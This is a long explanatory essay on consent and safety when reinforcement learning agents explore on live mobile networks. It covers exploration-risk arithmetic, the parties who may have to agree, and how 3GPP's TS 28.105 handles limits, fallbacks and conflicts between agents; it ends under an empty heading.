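# Consent and safety when reinforcement learning runs on a live production system

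## What live reinforcement learning is and who may have to agree to it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward over time. A bad trial in a game or simulator harms no one. Live RL runs the trials on a system in productive use, such as a mobile network, a cooling plant or an online service, so a bad trial affects people who depend on the system and may never learn that the trial took place.

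Engineers accept that risk largely because they have no alternative. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out that good simulators are rare because some systems, such as data-centre cooling plants, are too complex to model well, and others vary too much between installations. Without a good simulator, the agent has to learn on the real system and perform acceptably the whole time. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues raise the social side of the same problem. Automated experiments now affect infrastructure that large populations depend on, including transport and healthcare, and questions about how the experiments affect users are still open.

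### A controller for transmit power

A mobile network consists of cells, each the area that one transmitter covers. More transmit power carries the signal further and through thicker walls, but it also uses more electricity and interferes with neighbouring cells, so turning the power down can help. In *Collaborative Multi-BS Power Management for Dense Radio Access Network* (2023), better power settings reduced average interference more than average signal strength, and download rates held up. The right setting changes with traffic and with the neighbours' settings, so the problem suits RL. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Power Control and Rate Adaptation* (2016), Ghadimi, Calabrese and colleagues designed an RL controller for this at Huawei and reported energy savings and fairer service across users, but only in simulation.

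The *state* is what the agent observes at a given moment: the load on each cell, the number of connected phones, the signal quality, the present power. An *action* moves a cell's power up or down or leaves it alone. The *reward* is a number that the operator's software computes afterwards, for example download speed minus penalties for energy use and dropped calls. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns a state into an action. At step t the agent observes state s_t, draws an action a_t from π(· | s_t) and receives reward r_t, and the network moves to state s_{t+1}. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total

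r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An agent cannot learn the effect of an action it never takes, so it must sometimes pick actions whose results are uncertain. This is called *exploration*. The simplest rule is to choose at random in a fixed share of decisions, say 5%, and otherwise take the action that currently seems best.

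A loss counts in training only if a designer has written it into the reward. In *DRL-driven RAN Slicing Management*, Garcia-Fernandez, Vera-Soto and colleagues (2026) built an agent that divides one 5G cell's capacity among four "slices", virtual networks that share the same equipment. Two slices carry safety-critical vehicle traffic and two carry ordinary broadband. If either vehicle slice exceeds its latency limit, the reward is only a penalty proportional to the delay. Otherwise the agent earns reward for broadband speed and loses some for assigning capacity that nobody uses. This priority is sensible, but it means that the reward does not measure how badly broadband users are faring while a vehicle slice is over its limit.

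### Live or simulated, online or offline

Whether an agent acts on a working network or an imitation of it is a separate question from when it learns, though the two are often confused. ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), the European publication of a specification from the mobile-standards body 3GPP, describes online and offline modes of learning. In online mode, the agent learns in real time from the results of its own actions, while in offline mode it learns from a stored record of past states, actions and rewards.

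| | Online mode | Offline mode |
|---|---|---|
| Live system | The agent tries power settings on the working network and learns from each result | The agent learns from the working network's logs and tries nothing while it trains |
| Simulated system | The agent tries power settings in a simulator, as freely as it likes | The agent learns from records that a simulator or test installation produced |

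Only live online training exposes real users to trial actions while the agent is still learning. The word "online" alone does not show that training was live. *FAROS* (2026), another slicing controller, has "online" in its full title, but its evaluation used recorded traffic from an experimental platform. Data from a real network can also be used to train agents in a simulator. The Norwegian operator Telenor did this with Ericsson, and the energy saving it announced, up to 4% for radio units, is a simulated result.

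Offline training does not guarantee users' safety either. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a usual cycle in which engineers train a first policy on the old controller's logs, run it on the real system, collect new logs, train a second policy on those, and repeat. Although all the training is offline, each run between training rounds is a trial on the live system. Ericsson's *Online and offline Reinforcement Learning* adds that estimates from logged data are hard to trust, so engineers often back them up with A/B tests or a gradual release, both of which expose some users to a policy before anyone knows how well it works. Someone who asks only whether the training is offline can therefore get a truthful yes without learning about these trials.

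Two trials show how the categories mix in practice. Ericsson's *AI*, the vendor's own account, describes a project with Swisscom that covered 163 cells in Ticino and optimised the transmit power of 100 of them. The agent did all its exploring on a digital twin, a software replica of the network, and the operator then applied the final values directly. After two rounds of power and antenna changes, Ericsson reports 20% less transmit power and 5.5% more throughput. In Malaga, an agent that adjusted antenna tilt for the operator MásMóvil trained first in a simulator, then kept learning on the live network for five weeks, through eight rounds of changes. Elsewhere Ericsson writes that people in the field typically consider online exploration on live networks "too risky to be of practical value". That view is compatible with the Malaga trial if the risk lies mainly in an untrained agent's erratic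 early trials.

### What a small exploration rate adds up to

Suppose the operator runs the power controller on 100 cells and the agent sets each cell's power every 15 minutes. A day has 96 such intervals, so the agent makes 9,600 decisions a day. If 5% of them are exploratory, that is 480 exploratory actions. If 2% of those degrade service, the network has 9.6 degradations a day, or about 10. All these inputs are hypothetical, but the calculation carries over to any system of the kind:

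degradations per day = cells × decisions per cell per day × exploration rate × share of exploratory actions that do harm

With 480 actions a day and a 2% chance of degradation from each, an operator that agrees to this trial should expect a degradation every two and a half hours on average. If the actions are independent, the chance of a day without any degradation is 0.98⁴⁸⁰, or about 1 in 16,000.

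Cutting the exploration rate to 0.1% reduces this to about one degradation every five days, but that may not remove the need for consent. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021), a theoretical paper on learning from experiments that adjust as they run, takes the view that experiments that keep trying every option, even at a vanishing rate, must meet the ethical rules for ordinary randomised trials. These include informed consent and a favourable balance of risk and benefit for each option.

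A count of degradations still leaves out how the harm arrives, and there are four routes.

A single action can do damage. In a packet-level simulation in *FAROS*, a 10% cut in radio capacity raised the mean delay from 86 to 119 milliseconds, while useful throughput fell by only about half a percent. The added delay might disrupt a voice call, though it would hardly affect a file download. If the agent's reward were based on throughput alone, the reward would barely fall.

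Small losses can also add up in a few cells while barely changing the average. If each of the 9.6 daily degradations lasts one 15-minute interval, together they take up 144 of 144,000 cell-minutes, or 0.1% of the service. If they were spread evenly, each cell would have 15 minutes of degraded service about every ten days. But an agent that explores most where it has the least data could concentrate much of the loss in a handful of unusual cells. For this reason, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that performance for the worst-off user may matter more than average reward.

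Some effects come late. The same paper mentions wear on motors and build-up in pipes, which the agent does not observe, and rewards that take months to arrive. Discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every 15 minutes, a loss one day later counts for 38% of an immediate one, and a loss one week later for about 0.1%. Losing a subscriber who changes operator after a month of dropped calls therefore counts for almost nothing.

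Finally, the experiment can harm people outside it. Ericsson acknowledges that changing the power or tilt in one cell also affects users in the surrounding cells. If each change reaches six neighbours, the 480 exploratory actions affect up to 3,360 of the day's 9,600 cell-intervals, or about a third, although the agent explores in only a twentieth of them. Ericsson includes the nearest neighbours' performance in each cell's reward, which gives the agent an incentive to avoid harming them, but this does not inform the users in those cells or ask for their consent. Measuring live networks poses a similar problem. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) describes service disruptions, overloads and crashes that researchers may cause on systems they do not understand well enough.

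### The parties

The *Menlo Report*, a set of ethical principles for research on information and communication technology, treats the identification of stakeholders as part of the same task as informed consent. For the power controller, there are at least five parties:

- The developer builds the agent and writes the reward. In 3GPP's vocabulary the function that carries out the training is the "producer".
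- The system owner, here the mobile operator, decides whether the agent gets access to the network. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the performance of the initial policy often settles this, since an owner usually has a minimum that the system must respect.
- The consumer requests the training. ETSI allows the consumer to be an operator, but also a network function or a management function, that is, a piece of software.
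- End users are the subscribers whose phones connect to the 100 cells.
- Outsiders have no part in the arrangement and still bear its effects. They include people in the surrounding cells, visitors who pass through, and anyone who is trying to call a subscriber in a degraded cell.

One organisation may fill several of these roles. An operator that builds its own agent, requests the training and owns the network can give every agreement the technical process requires without consulting anyone else. It also keeps the energy savings, while subscribers and outsiders are the ones affected during the quarter-hours when the network performs badly.

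### Consent, and what people mistake for it

When one party consents, it agrees to let another do something to it, under a certain description of what the other will do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informed Consent*). Such consent makes a moral difference because it can "permit acts that would otherwise be rights violations" (*Understanding, Communication, and Consent*).

A contract sets obligations between the parties who sign it. A subscriber's contract may promise a level of service or disclaim one, and it may contain consent to experiments if it describes them. It cannot give permission on behalf of someone in a neighbouring network cell who did not sign it. Authorisation checks that a party is permitted to make a request. ETSI applies its authorisation procedures to every training case, and they establish that the right consumer is making the request, but not that anyone affected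 has agreed. Notice means telling people, for example with a text message that says "we are testing new power settings this month". It becomes part of a consent process only if the recipient can do something about it. Sometimes people are not even given notice. *Ethics and Internet Measurements* recounts an experiment in which Facebook neither asked its subjects beforehand nor told them afterwards.

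Consent is explicit when someone states it, in a signature or a recorded approval, and implied when it is inferred from conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who does not protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe. The silence counts as consent because patient and nurse share a convention about what it means. Mobile customers and operators share no convention that staying with an operator means accepting random changes in transmit power. A consumer's request for live training is at least about the training, but it gives little indication of how much loss the consumer accepts.

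Predefined consent is consent given in advance for a class of actions within stated limits. Live RL practically needs it, since nobody can approve 480 actions a day one at a time. The difficulty is deciding how broad the class may be. Bioethicists usually object to letting a patient approve whatever the physician thinks best, although US federal rules have since 2018 allowed trial participants to authorise future uses of donated blood without a fresh consent for each. By analogy, a person can assess "any power change of up to 1 decibel on these 100 cells in June" but not "whatever optimises the network".

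Researchers who cannot reach the affected people often ask someone else to consent on their behalf. A draft on safe internet measurement from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) lists this "proxy consent" beside informed and implied consent. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) relies on it for an RL system that acts against abuse on live social networks. The paper rightly argues that asking users was impractical, because nobody can predict whom the classifiers will flag as abusive, and the researchers would have needed consent from the entire user base or from each user at the moment of action. They instead treated the networks' agreement to the research as institutional consent, and compared it to a university's consent for measurements on its campus. But a proxy's agreement means most when the proxy shares the interests of the people it represents, and a user whom the network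 has wrongly flagged has interests opposed to the network's. The same doubt applies to a mobile operator that consents for its subscribers to a trial that cuts its own electricity bill.

### What valid consent requires

In medicine, where the doctrine of consent is most developed, consent is valid only if it is informed and voluntary and the person giving it is capable of deciding. Applied to live RL, these requirements become four conditions.

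The party asked to consent needs to know what the agent may change, how often it explores, what could go wrong and for whom. Uncertainty about the outcome does not in itself rule out consent, since medical ethics accepts consent to early trials whose side effects nobody yet knows. But consent is not informed if the operator conceals a known estimate, for example by announcing "minor optimisation work" when it expects ten degradations a day.

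The choice is real only if people can refuse without giving up too much. A subscriber who can opt out from a settings page has a real choice, but someone who would have to give up their phone because only one operator covers their village hardly does.

The consent needs to specify the permitted actions, the cells and hours, and the largest performance loss that the party will tolerate. Engineers have methods for keeping exploration within such a loss limit, but somebody must first set it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that operators often assume their safety constraints without specifying them.

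The party must also be able to withdraw. In medicine, a patient's change of mind overrides any earlier agreement. On a network, the equivalent is a fallback, prepared in advance, that restores the previous settings or switches to a controller that does not learn.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits the consent requirement roughly to substantial interventions, and US rules waive the information requirement for some studies of minimal risk. An operator could reasonably argue that fifteen minutes of slow service is too minor to require consent, and that its engineers already retune the network every week without asking anyone. This argument is weaker for exploration than for ordinary maintenance. Engineers make changes they expect to improve service, whereas an exploring agent may well try an action it currently estimates to be worse than the best one it knows, giving the user worse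 service so that it can learn. How much that matters depends on the size of the loss and which users it affects.

Withdrawal is the hardest consent condition to meet in a mobile network. All the phones in a cell share one transmit power, so a single subscriber cannot leave the trial while the others stay in. If one subscriber objects, the operator must either stop exploration for the whole cell or keep that subscriber in the trial. In practice, the operator decides whether to stop, and subscribers and outsiders depend on the limits it sets before the learning starts.

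## How the mobile-network standard limits trial and error on a live network

If subscribers depend on limits that the operator sets before the learning starts, the operator needs a way to tell whoever trains the agent what those limits are. 3GPP has been drafting one since 2024. Its network-management group first gathered proposals from equipment makers for a study report, TR 28.858, then added some of them to TS 28.105, the AI-management specification that ETSI publishes. The October 2025 version, V19.3.0, is part of Release 19 of 3GPP's standards.

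In August 2024, Huawei, Samsung, Nokia and ZTE proposed a change (a "pCR") to a 3GPP draft, *Rel-19 pCR TR 28.858 add use cases, requirements for reinforcement learning management*. They called possible harm to the network the main drawback of RL and warned that exploration "may result in unsafe operations causing network performance degradations". In their example, which resembles the power controller, an agent changes a transmitter's power to repair poor coverage, observes the signal strength across the area and receives a performance score as its reward. The companies gave no measured case of harm and no estimate of how often it would occur, so their warning is based on engineering judgement. The warning appears almost word for word in V19.3.0.

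Between August and October, the four companies changed their proposed remedy more than their warning. In August they asked for exploration in a "controlled environment", a vague term. In October, in 3GPP's *Rel-19 pCR TR 28.858 Add New Requirements and Possible Solution* (2024), they offered "a stable training configuration" as an alternative and added that a higher exploration rate always makes training more efficient and the degradation more severe. Degradation does increase with the exploration rate, but training does not always become more efficient, because an agent that explores at every decision wastes many trials on settings that earlier trials have shown to be poor.

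V19.3.0 drops that claim and states the remedy more exactly. The agent has to explore within a controlled range of settings, so that its actions do not violate the system's performance requirements. A fixed range cannot ensure this by itself. Halving a cell's power, a cut of 3 decibels, may pass unnoticed at three in the morning but drop calls at six in the evening. Whoever sets the range has to choose one that is safe in the worst conditions the agent will meet, or also restrict the conditions in which it explores.

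### What a consumer can specify

A consumer's request for RL training can include a record named RLRequirement, which holds the consumer's limits. The table compares the limits in the 2024 drafts with what 3GPP adopted.

| Limit | In the drafts from | Requirement in V19.3.0 | Field in RLRequirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator or live network | August 2024 | REQ-RL_TRAIN_04 | rLEnvironmentType |
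| Area, equipment and hours | August 2024 | REQ-RL_TRAIN_05 | rLEnvironmentScope |
| Range of settings the agent may try | October 2024 | REQ-RL_TRAIN_07 | none |
| Network performance during training | October 2024 | REQ-RL_TRAIN_06 | rLPerformanceRequirements |
| Equipment the agent's actions may affect | November 2024 | REQ-RL_TRAIN_08 | rLImpactedScope |

Producers do not have to offer any of these limits. All eight RL requirements in V19.3.0 use "should", which 3GPP uses for recommendations, rather than "shall", which it uses for obligations. Three of these requirements cover what a consumer can find out, such as whether the producer supports RL. The four fields in RLRequirement are also optional. A vendor could therefore sell a conforming RL training service that accepts no performance limit. However, a producer "shall" let an authorised consumer request and suspend training, and a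 producer that supports RL has to provide a field showing whether it trains in simulators, on real networks or both.

The standard includes a requirement to limit the range of settings that the agent may try, but no field for specifying that range. The October draft had one, RLConfigurationScope, and Nokia still listed it among the planned additions in November, in 3GPP's *Rel-19 pCR TR 28.858 Enhance solution and evaluation for management of RL* (2024). An operator that wants to permit power changes of up to 1 decibel now has to arrange this with the vendor another way, such as through a contract or the vendor's own software settings. The gap is odd because V19.3.0 relies on the range to keep exploration safe, and because a range can prevent a harmful action, whereas a performance limit can only detect the damage. RLRequirement also has no field for the exploration rate, so the consumer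 cannot directly cap the number of trials.

**Area, equipment and hours.** The consumer can describe the training environment by listing pieces of equipment, marking a geographical area or giving a time window. If it marks an area, the environment is the set of network nodes serving that area. The time window is ambiguous because it can mean either the hours in which the model should train or the hours in which the trained model should work. An operator that enters "01:00 to 05:00" to keep trials away from the evening peak could get a model that is meant for use at night but trains at any hour. The October draft also let the consumer specify the network load, but V19.3.0 does not, so an operator that wants exploration only in lightly loaded cells has to guess when cells will be lightly loaded.

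**Equipment outside the trial.** In 3GPP's *R19 pCR TR 28.858 Update the Reinforcement Learning Use Case* (November 2024), ZTE and Nokia argued that the agent and its environment cannot be separated, because the environment includes the phones and adjacent base stations that the agent's actions affect, as well as the base station that runs it. Their draft therefore widened the environment's scope to cover everything affected. 3GPP later created a separate field for affected equipment but kept ZTE and Nokia's sentence in the description of the original field.

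V19.3.0 therefore defines rLEnvironmentScope in two ways. In the description of the record, the field covers the equipment that takes part in the training and the equipment affected by the agent's actions. In the list of attributes, it covers only where the agent is located, and rLImpactedScope covers the rest. Suppose an operator wants the agent to explore on 100 cells and accepts side effects on 40 cells around them. If the operator follows the first definition, it lists all 140 cells in rLEnvironmentScope, and a producer that follows the second will conclude that the agent may act on all of them. The operator can avoid this by filling in both fields and confirming with the producer how it reads them.

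The requirement describes the field for affected equipment as the *allowed* scope of the effects, which makes it a limit, but radio interference does not stop at the listed equipment. To stay within the limit, the producer has to know how far the effects of each action reach, and checking this requires measuring cells outside the list. The field identifies network equipment, an area or a period. ZTE and Nokia's argument included subscribers' phones, but a consumer can only include them indirectly, through the cells that serve them.

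### How a performance limit works

When a consumer prefers training on the live network, it can tell the producer how much performance the network may lose during training. ETSI gives three examples of such limits: a lower bound, an acceptable range and a maximum rate of deterioration. The producer is supposed to adapt the training to meet the limit, for instance by exploring less, but 3GPP does not prescribe a method for doing this.

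How well a limit protects a cell's users depends on whether it is an absolute speed or a percentage loss. Suppose the operator sets a lower bound of 20 megabits per second on each cell's average download speed. A cell that normally delivers 50 could lose 60% of its speed without breaching the limit, while a cell that normally delivers 21 could lose less than 5%. A maximum deterioration of 5% would allow both cells the same proportional loss, to 47.5 and 19.95 respectively. But a percentage limit needs a baseline, and the RL clause does not define one. If the producer compares a Friday evening with the average for the whole week, it could mistake ordinary congestion for damage from the agent. A comparison with the same hour a week earlier would be fairer.

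The consumer also has to decide what to average over. If the limit is a 2% fall in average throughput across 100 equally busy cells, one cell can lose all service without breaching it, because the average falls by only 1%. A separate limit for each cell would catch this, but normal variation would trigger it more often. Either choice can be reasonable, but the consumer can fill in a field that holds only a list of thresholds without considering which to use.

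The consumer can also name the performance measures it cares about, to guide the producer in setting the reward. ZTE and Nokia contributed this addition in November 2024. It could help with losses that the reward would otherwise miss, such as delay. But 3GPP does not standardise rewards, states or actions, and the producer still decides how to turn measurements into a reward. A consumer that names delay has no standard way to check whether or how much the reward accounts for it.

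### The three fallbacks

A performance limit is useful only if there is a fallback when the network breaches it. The August 2024 draft had one fallback, switching from RL to a solution without RL. By October there were two more, returning to the last time step and terminating the RL process. V19.3.0 has all three, which differ in how much they undo.

*Switching to a non-RL solution* takes control away from the agent. The power controller's 100 cells would return to fixed settings or to a rule that engineers wrote. This is the most complete of the three options, provided that the operator has kept the old controller ready. The operator has to maintain that controller during training, because new buildings or base stations may make its settings unsuitable after a few months.

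*Returning to the last time step* reverses the most recent action. If the agent cuts a cell's power at 10:00 and calls begin to drop, the controller restores the power that the cell had before 10:00, and the agent can continue to learn. This works well when a single action causes harm that appears quickly, but badly when the harm builds up. If the agent cuts the power by 1 decibel every 15 minutes for two hours, the cell ends up transmitting at 16% of its original power, and undoing the last cut only brings it back to 20%. In either case, the fallback cannot restore the calls that people have already lost. It also does not prevent the agent from trying the same action again, unless the training makes the agent less likely to choose it.

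The effect of *terminating the RL process* depends on which part of the agent stops. 3GPP divides an agent into a training component, which learns, and an inference component, which chooses the actions. According to V19.3.0, the inference component continues to operate if the operator discontinues online training. The policy learned so far then still controls the network, including any mistake that led the operator to stop the training. Termination makes people safe only if it also stops the inference component and something else takes over.

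The October draft began from the idea that the consumer should be able to specify the conditions for falling back. V19.3.0 lets the consumer set the threshold, but the producer can decide what to do after a breach. For example, an operator that sets a limit for an emergency-call cell may expect an immediate return to the old controller, while the producer undoes one step and continues. The two need to agree on the response beforehand, but RLRequirement has no field for it.

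The description of the fallbacks also calls for a set of fallback actions in case the agent "behaves in an unexpected manner", but none of the eight formal RL requirements obliges a producer to have one. Unexpected behaviour is also a different trigger from a breached threshold, because an agent can degrade the network through ordinary exploration and can behave strangely for some time before any average changes.

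The consumer can suspend or cancel an RL training request through fields in the request, as with any other training request, and can cancel it while training is in progress. This gives the consumer something like the right to withdraw that valid consent requires. But cancelling the request, like terminating a process, may leave the learned policy in control. Someone also has to notice the harm first, and if the operator collects measurements every 15 minutes, a bad setting can last that long before anyone has a reason to intervene.

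### Two agents and one setting

The discussion so far has covered only one agent on the network, but an operator may well train several, each for a different purpose. 3GPP's *Rel-19 pCR TR 28.858 add evaluation and conclusions for conflict management* (2024), a draft from Huawei and Nokia, gives an example of how two agents can interfere with each other and includes proposals for dealing with it.

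One agent does load balancing: it moves phones from crowded cells to quieter ones. The other does mobility robustness optimisation, which means reducing the number of connections that fail when a phone passes from one cell to the next. Both observe the load on the cells, and both adjust the same setting, the *cell individual offset*. This is a number of decibels that the network adds to a cell's measured signal when it decides whether a phone should move there. In simplified form, a phone moves from cell A to cell B when

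signal of B + offset of B > signal of A + margin

Suppose a phone receives A at −90 dBm and B at −92 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt, so a number closer to zero is stronger), and the margin is 3 decibels. The phone moves to B if B's signal plus the offset is greater than A's signal plus the margin, which is −87. With an offset of 0, B's total is −92, so the phone stays with A. With an offset of 6, B's total is −86, so the phone moves to B. The load-balancing agent raises the offset when A is crowded. If some of the phones it moves then lose their connection because B is too weak for them, the other agent may lower the offset again.

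Each agent also learns from results that the other has altered. Suppose that raising the offset by 2 decibels takes 10 percentage points off A's load. If the load-balancing agent does this just as the other agent lowers the offset by 2 decibels, the load stays the same, and the load-balancing agent records that its action had no effect. If both agents later raise the offset by 2 decibels at once, the load falls by 20 points, and the load-balancing agent records the whole drop as the effect of its own action, which is twice the true effect.

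If the second agent's changes were random and cancelled out on average, the errors would mostly disappear over many trials. But the second agent is learning as well. Write a for the load-balancing agent's action, b for the other agent's action and π′ for the other agent's policy. The load-balancing agent does not observe b, so the probability that it is trying to learn, of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, is

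P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π′(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Every time the other agent updates π′, this probability changes, and part of what the load-balancing agent has learned becomes outdated. The load-balancing agent's updates affect the other agent in the same way. Huawei and Nokia therefore warned that the trained models may perform worse and that training may have difficulty converging on a stable policy.

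They treated the conflict mainly as a training error, but on a live network it also weakens the limits that protect users. If one consumer lets its agent shift the offset by up to 3 decibels and another consumer allows the same for a second agent, the two together can shift it by up to 6, which neither consumer agreed to. When performance then breaches a threshold, it is hard to tell which agent caused it. Returning to the last time step is also ambiguous, because restoring the offset one agent started from may erase the other's correction or bring back its mistake.

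Huawei and Nokia proposed that a training process that detects a conflict should suspend itself and record the conflict. The producer could put this information in the record of the running process or in the training report. The companies preferred the record of the running process because conflicts appear during training and are best resolved then. The consumer would compare the affected processes and suspend or cancel one of them. Alternatively, it could tell the producer in advance how to resolve conflicts. The draft had one requirement for the conflict warning and another for the advance instructions.

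In August 2025 Huawei proposed adding a more modest version of the rule to the specification, in 3GPP's *InputToDraftCR TS 28.105 for Add use case, requirements for training conflict management* (2025). Its single requirement was that the producer should be able to warn an authorised consumer of a conflict. Huawei wrote that if the proposal were rejected, the learning process "may fail if conflicts are not identified". V19.3.0, published two months later, has neither the requirement nor any other rule on training conflict in its RL clause.

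Release 19 excludes online mode, which may explain the omission, though 3GPP gives no reason. Two agents that learn from stored records do not disturb each other while they learn. The records can still mislead them if both agents were acting on the network when it produced those records.

An operator that knows about the problem can avoid it with the general tools in V19.3.0. It can train the load-balancing agent from 01:00 to 03:00 and the other from 03:00 to 05:00, or train them in areas far enough apart. Each training process also has a priority number, which the producer may use for scheduling. But the operator gets no warning of the problem. If two departments of the same company each request training from a producer, each can stay within its own limits without learning about the other.

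### A live network without online mode

V19.3.0 contains an apparent contradiction. A consumer may state a preference for training on the live network and set performance limits for it, but a note under the description of online mode reads, "RL in online mode is not supported in current release specifications."

3GPP's use of the word "online" partly explains why the note excludes online mode. In the October 2024 draft, the field for the type of environment had two possible values, "Online" for the real network and "Offline" for a simulation, so a note excluding online mode would have excluded the live network. In V19.3.0, the field's values are SIMULATION_ENVIRONMENTS and REAL_NETWORK_ENVIRONMENTS, and "online" refers only to the mode of learning. Read literally, the note therefore excludes online learning even in a simulator, where it would harm nobody, and allows offline learning in both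 environments.

Offline learning can still expose subscribers to exploration during the live runs between training rounds. 3GPP's design allows such runs because a separate function collects data for later training while the inference component acts on the network. The consumer's performance limits would be useful during these runs.

The wording of the limits makes that reading less certain. V19.3.0 describes rLPerformanceRequirements as limits for "online ML training", so under the specification's definitions the field would govern a mode that the release does not support. The phrase is more likely left over from earlier drafting. It was already in the October 2024 draft, where "online" meant the real network, and the same passage in V19.3.0 later refers to the real operational network. An operator that relies on the field for offline data collection would still be wise to ask the producer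 to confirm that it applies the limits there.

RLRequirement lets the consumer choose the environment but not the mode, online or offline. One of the eight requirements recommends that a producer report which mode it offers, but the record in which a producer lists its learning technologies has no field for this. As long as Release 19 excludes online mode, a consumer that selects REAL_NETWORK_ENVIRONMENTS can assume it will get offline training. If a later release allows online mode without changing the fields, the same selection could expose subscribers to an agent that learns as it acts.

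3GPP does not explain the exclusion, but its description of online mode gives good reasons for caution. An offline model can go through testing and emulation before deployment in the target network, but in online mode these may not be separate steps. If the training and inference components are in different places, each new version of the model may also pass from one to the other without an outside trigger. An operator that approved the first version would then have no natural point to approve the next one.

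Release 19 provides no standard way to manage online RL, but it does not prohibit it. An operator and a vendor can still arrange it between themselves, as live trials such as the one in Malaga show. The limits, the fallbacks and the right to stop then depend on their private agreement.

Later versions appear to have changed little. In February 2026 Nokia proposed corrections to V19.4.0 in 3GPP's *Use case ambiguities and descriptions* (2026). The RL clause reproduced there still excludes online mode and has no rule on training conflict. In its summary, Nokia promises explicit assumptions for both RL and federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without exchanging their data. The text adds them only for federated learning, where all participants would have to guarantee secure handling of the updates before training could begin. It sets no comparable precondition for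 RL on a live network.

In 3GPP's code repository, ruiyue's *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19* has since updated the specification's data model from version 19.4.0 to 19.5.0, with a 2026 copyright date. The edit adds five lines and removes ten, which suggests maintenance more than a new approach to live learning. Work on stricter limits has shifted to the Release 20 study, where Ericsson's *Rel-20 Pseudo-CR TR 28.882 Add solution for use case on RL* (2026) proposes separating the targets an agent should pursue from the constraints that restrict its exploration.

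## What counts as consent in the mobile-network standards

The consumer supplies the limits in RLRequirement. These limits could be read as consent, meaning that whoever asks for training on a live network and states how much loss it will tolerate has agreed to the trials. The text neither supports nor excludes this reading, because neither the RL clause in V19.3.0 nor the definitions of its RL fields mentions consent or agreement. Whether the reading holds depends on who the consumer is and how the training starts.

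### The request as consent

The case for treating the consumer's request as consent is strongest when the consumer is the operator that runs the network. Suppose the operator selects the live network for training, lists 100 of its own cells and accepts a 5% loss of download speed. It has chosen freely, has stated what it will tolerate and can suspend the training. A separate consent form would add little, because the operator has already told its contractor to do what the form would permit.

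The weak point is that the consumer can agree to exploration without an estimate of how often it will degrade the service. The consumer uses RLRequirement to tell the producer what it wants, but RLRequirement has no field for such an estimate from the producer. ETSI defines a similar record, PotentialImpactInfo, for model outputs. It lists the equipment that an output may affect and the performance measures that may improve or worsen. Before agreeing to any exploration, an operator could ask the producer for the same two lists and an estimate of how often the service would degrade.

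Many requests will also be vaguer than this one. To start training a new model, a consumer has to specify the model's purpose, such as analysing coverage problems, but the RL fields are optional and the environment-type field has no default value. If the consumer leaves that field empty, the producer may conclude that it is free to choose, although the consumer may never have thought about live trials. Even a completed field is weaker than a permission or a ban, since the RL clause calls the choice of environment a "preference". An operator that selects simulation probably means that the producer must stay off the live network, but the clause does not require this.

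A request is good evidence of consent only if it names the live network and states the limits on the trials. It should also give the hours when trials are allowed, because the producer decides when to start once it has accepted the request. An operator that gave no time window has to keep checking whether the trials have begun.

### Training that the producer starts

The producer can also start training without a request. According to ETSI, it may do so because the model performs poorly, the consumer has sent feedback or new data, or other data show that the network has changed. The producer then selects the data, trains the model and sends the results to consumers that have subscribed to them. These steps do not include a warning before training starts, and a consumer that has not subscribed may not hear about the training afterwards.

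The consumer has some influence because it can set performance thresholds that trigger retraining. An operator might, for example, ask for retraining when the rate of dropped calls exceeds 1%. This is a kind of agreement to retraining, but not to how the producer does it. Suppose the operator requested live training with a 5% limit in March, and in June a new shopping centre pushes dropped calls above 1%. The clause on producer-initiated training does not specify whether the limit from the March request still applies. The operator may assume that it does, while the producer may treat the retraining as a new run that needs its own limits, which nobody has set.

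Two controls could help. The consumer has the right to suspend training even when the producer started it. The consumer may also be able to set a policy for producer-initiated training in advance, which could settle whether the March limit applies. But V19.3.0 says only that training management "may include" such a policy.

The rules for *testing* a trained model are stricter. A producer that starts a test must let the consumer set a policy, and the text suggests contents such as a time window and a maximum number of iterations. This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing runs the model on a test dataset and disturbs no one, while live RL training can disturb every user in the area.

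### When the consumer is software

Suppose an operator runs energy-saving software, a management function with permission to request training. The function misses its electricity target and requests live training on 50 cells. The authorisation check succeeds, and training begins although no person has considered the risk.

The function cannot consent, so any consent must have come from the operator when it configured the function. A standing order at a bank works the same way. The bank's computer sends the money each month, and the payment is legitimate because the customer chose the amount and the recipient. If the operator's engineers decided that the function could request trials on these 50 cells at a loss of up to 5%, the request carries out their predefined consent. If they only gave the function access to the training service, they authorised it to make requests, but nobody agreed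 to a loss.

The records may not show which of these happened. The trainingRequestSource attribute identifies the entity that made the request, but not the person or policy behind it. To trace its consent, an operator has to keep its own record of who allowed each function to request live training, and within what limits.

### When several consumers share the cells

Mobile operators often share base stations, and different departments of one operator may also request training for the same cells. ETSI allows one or more consumers to trigger training, but the RL clause has no rule for combining their limits. If operator A accepts a 5% loss and operator B accepts 1%, the producer must apply 1% in the shared cells to stay within both limits. If B makes no request, the producer has no limit from B to apply and may have no record that B's customers use those cells.

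A's limit may do little to protect B's customers. Suppose A's customers account for 90% of the traffic in a shared cell and B's for 10%, and most of B's customers are at the edge of the cell. The agent lowers the transmit power, and B's traffic falls by half while A's stays the same. Total traffic falls by 5%, which is within A's limit, so A has consented to a loss that falls entirely on B's customers.

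If B is an authorised consumer, it can ask for a report on training that someone else requested, but the report covers the outcome, so it comes too late for B to consent. A's request can count as consent for a shared cell only if the sharing contract allows A to decide for both operators. Under the rule that Huawei and Nokia proposed for conflicts between training processes, consumers would have been warned if their agents interfered with each other. B has no agent, so the rule would not have filled this gap.

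### Where the specification does require agreement

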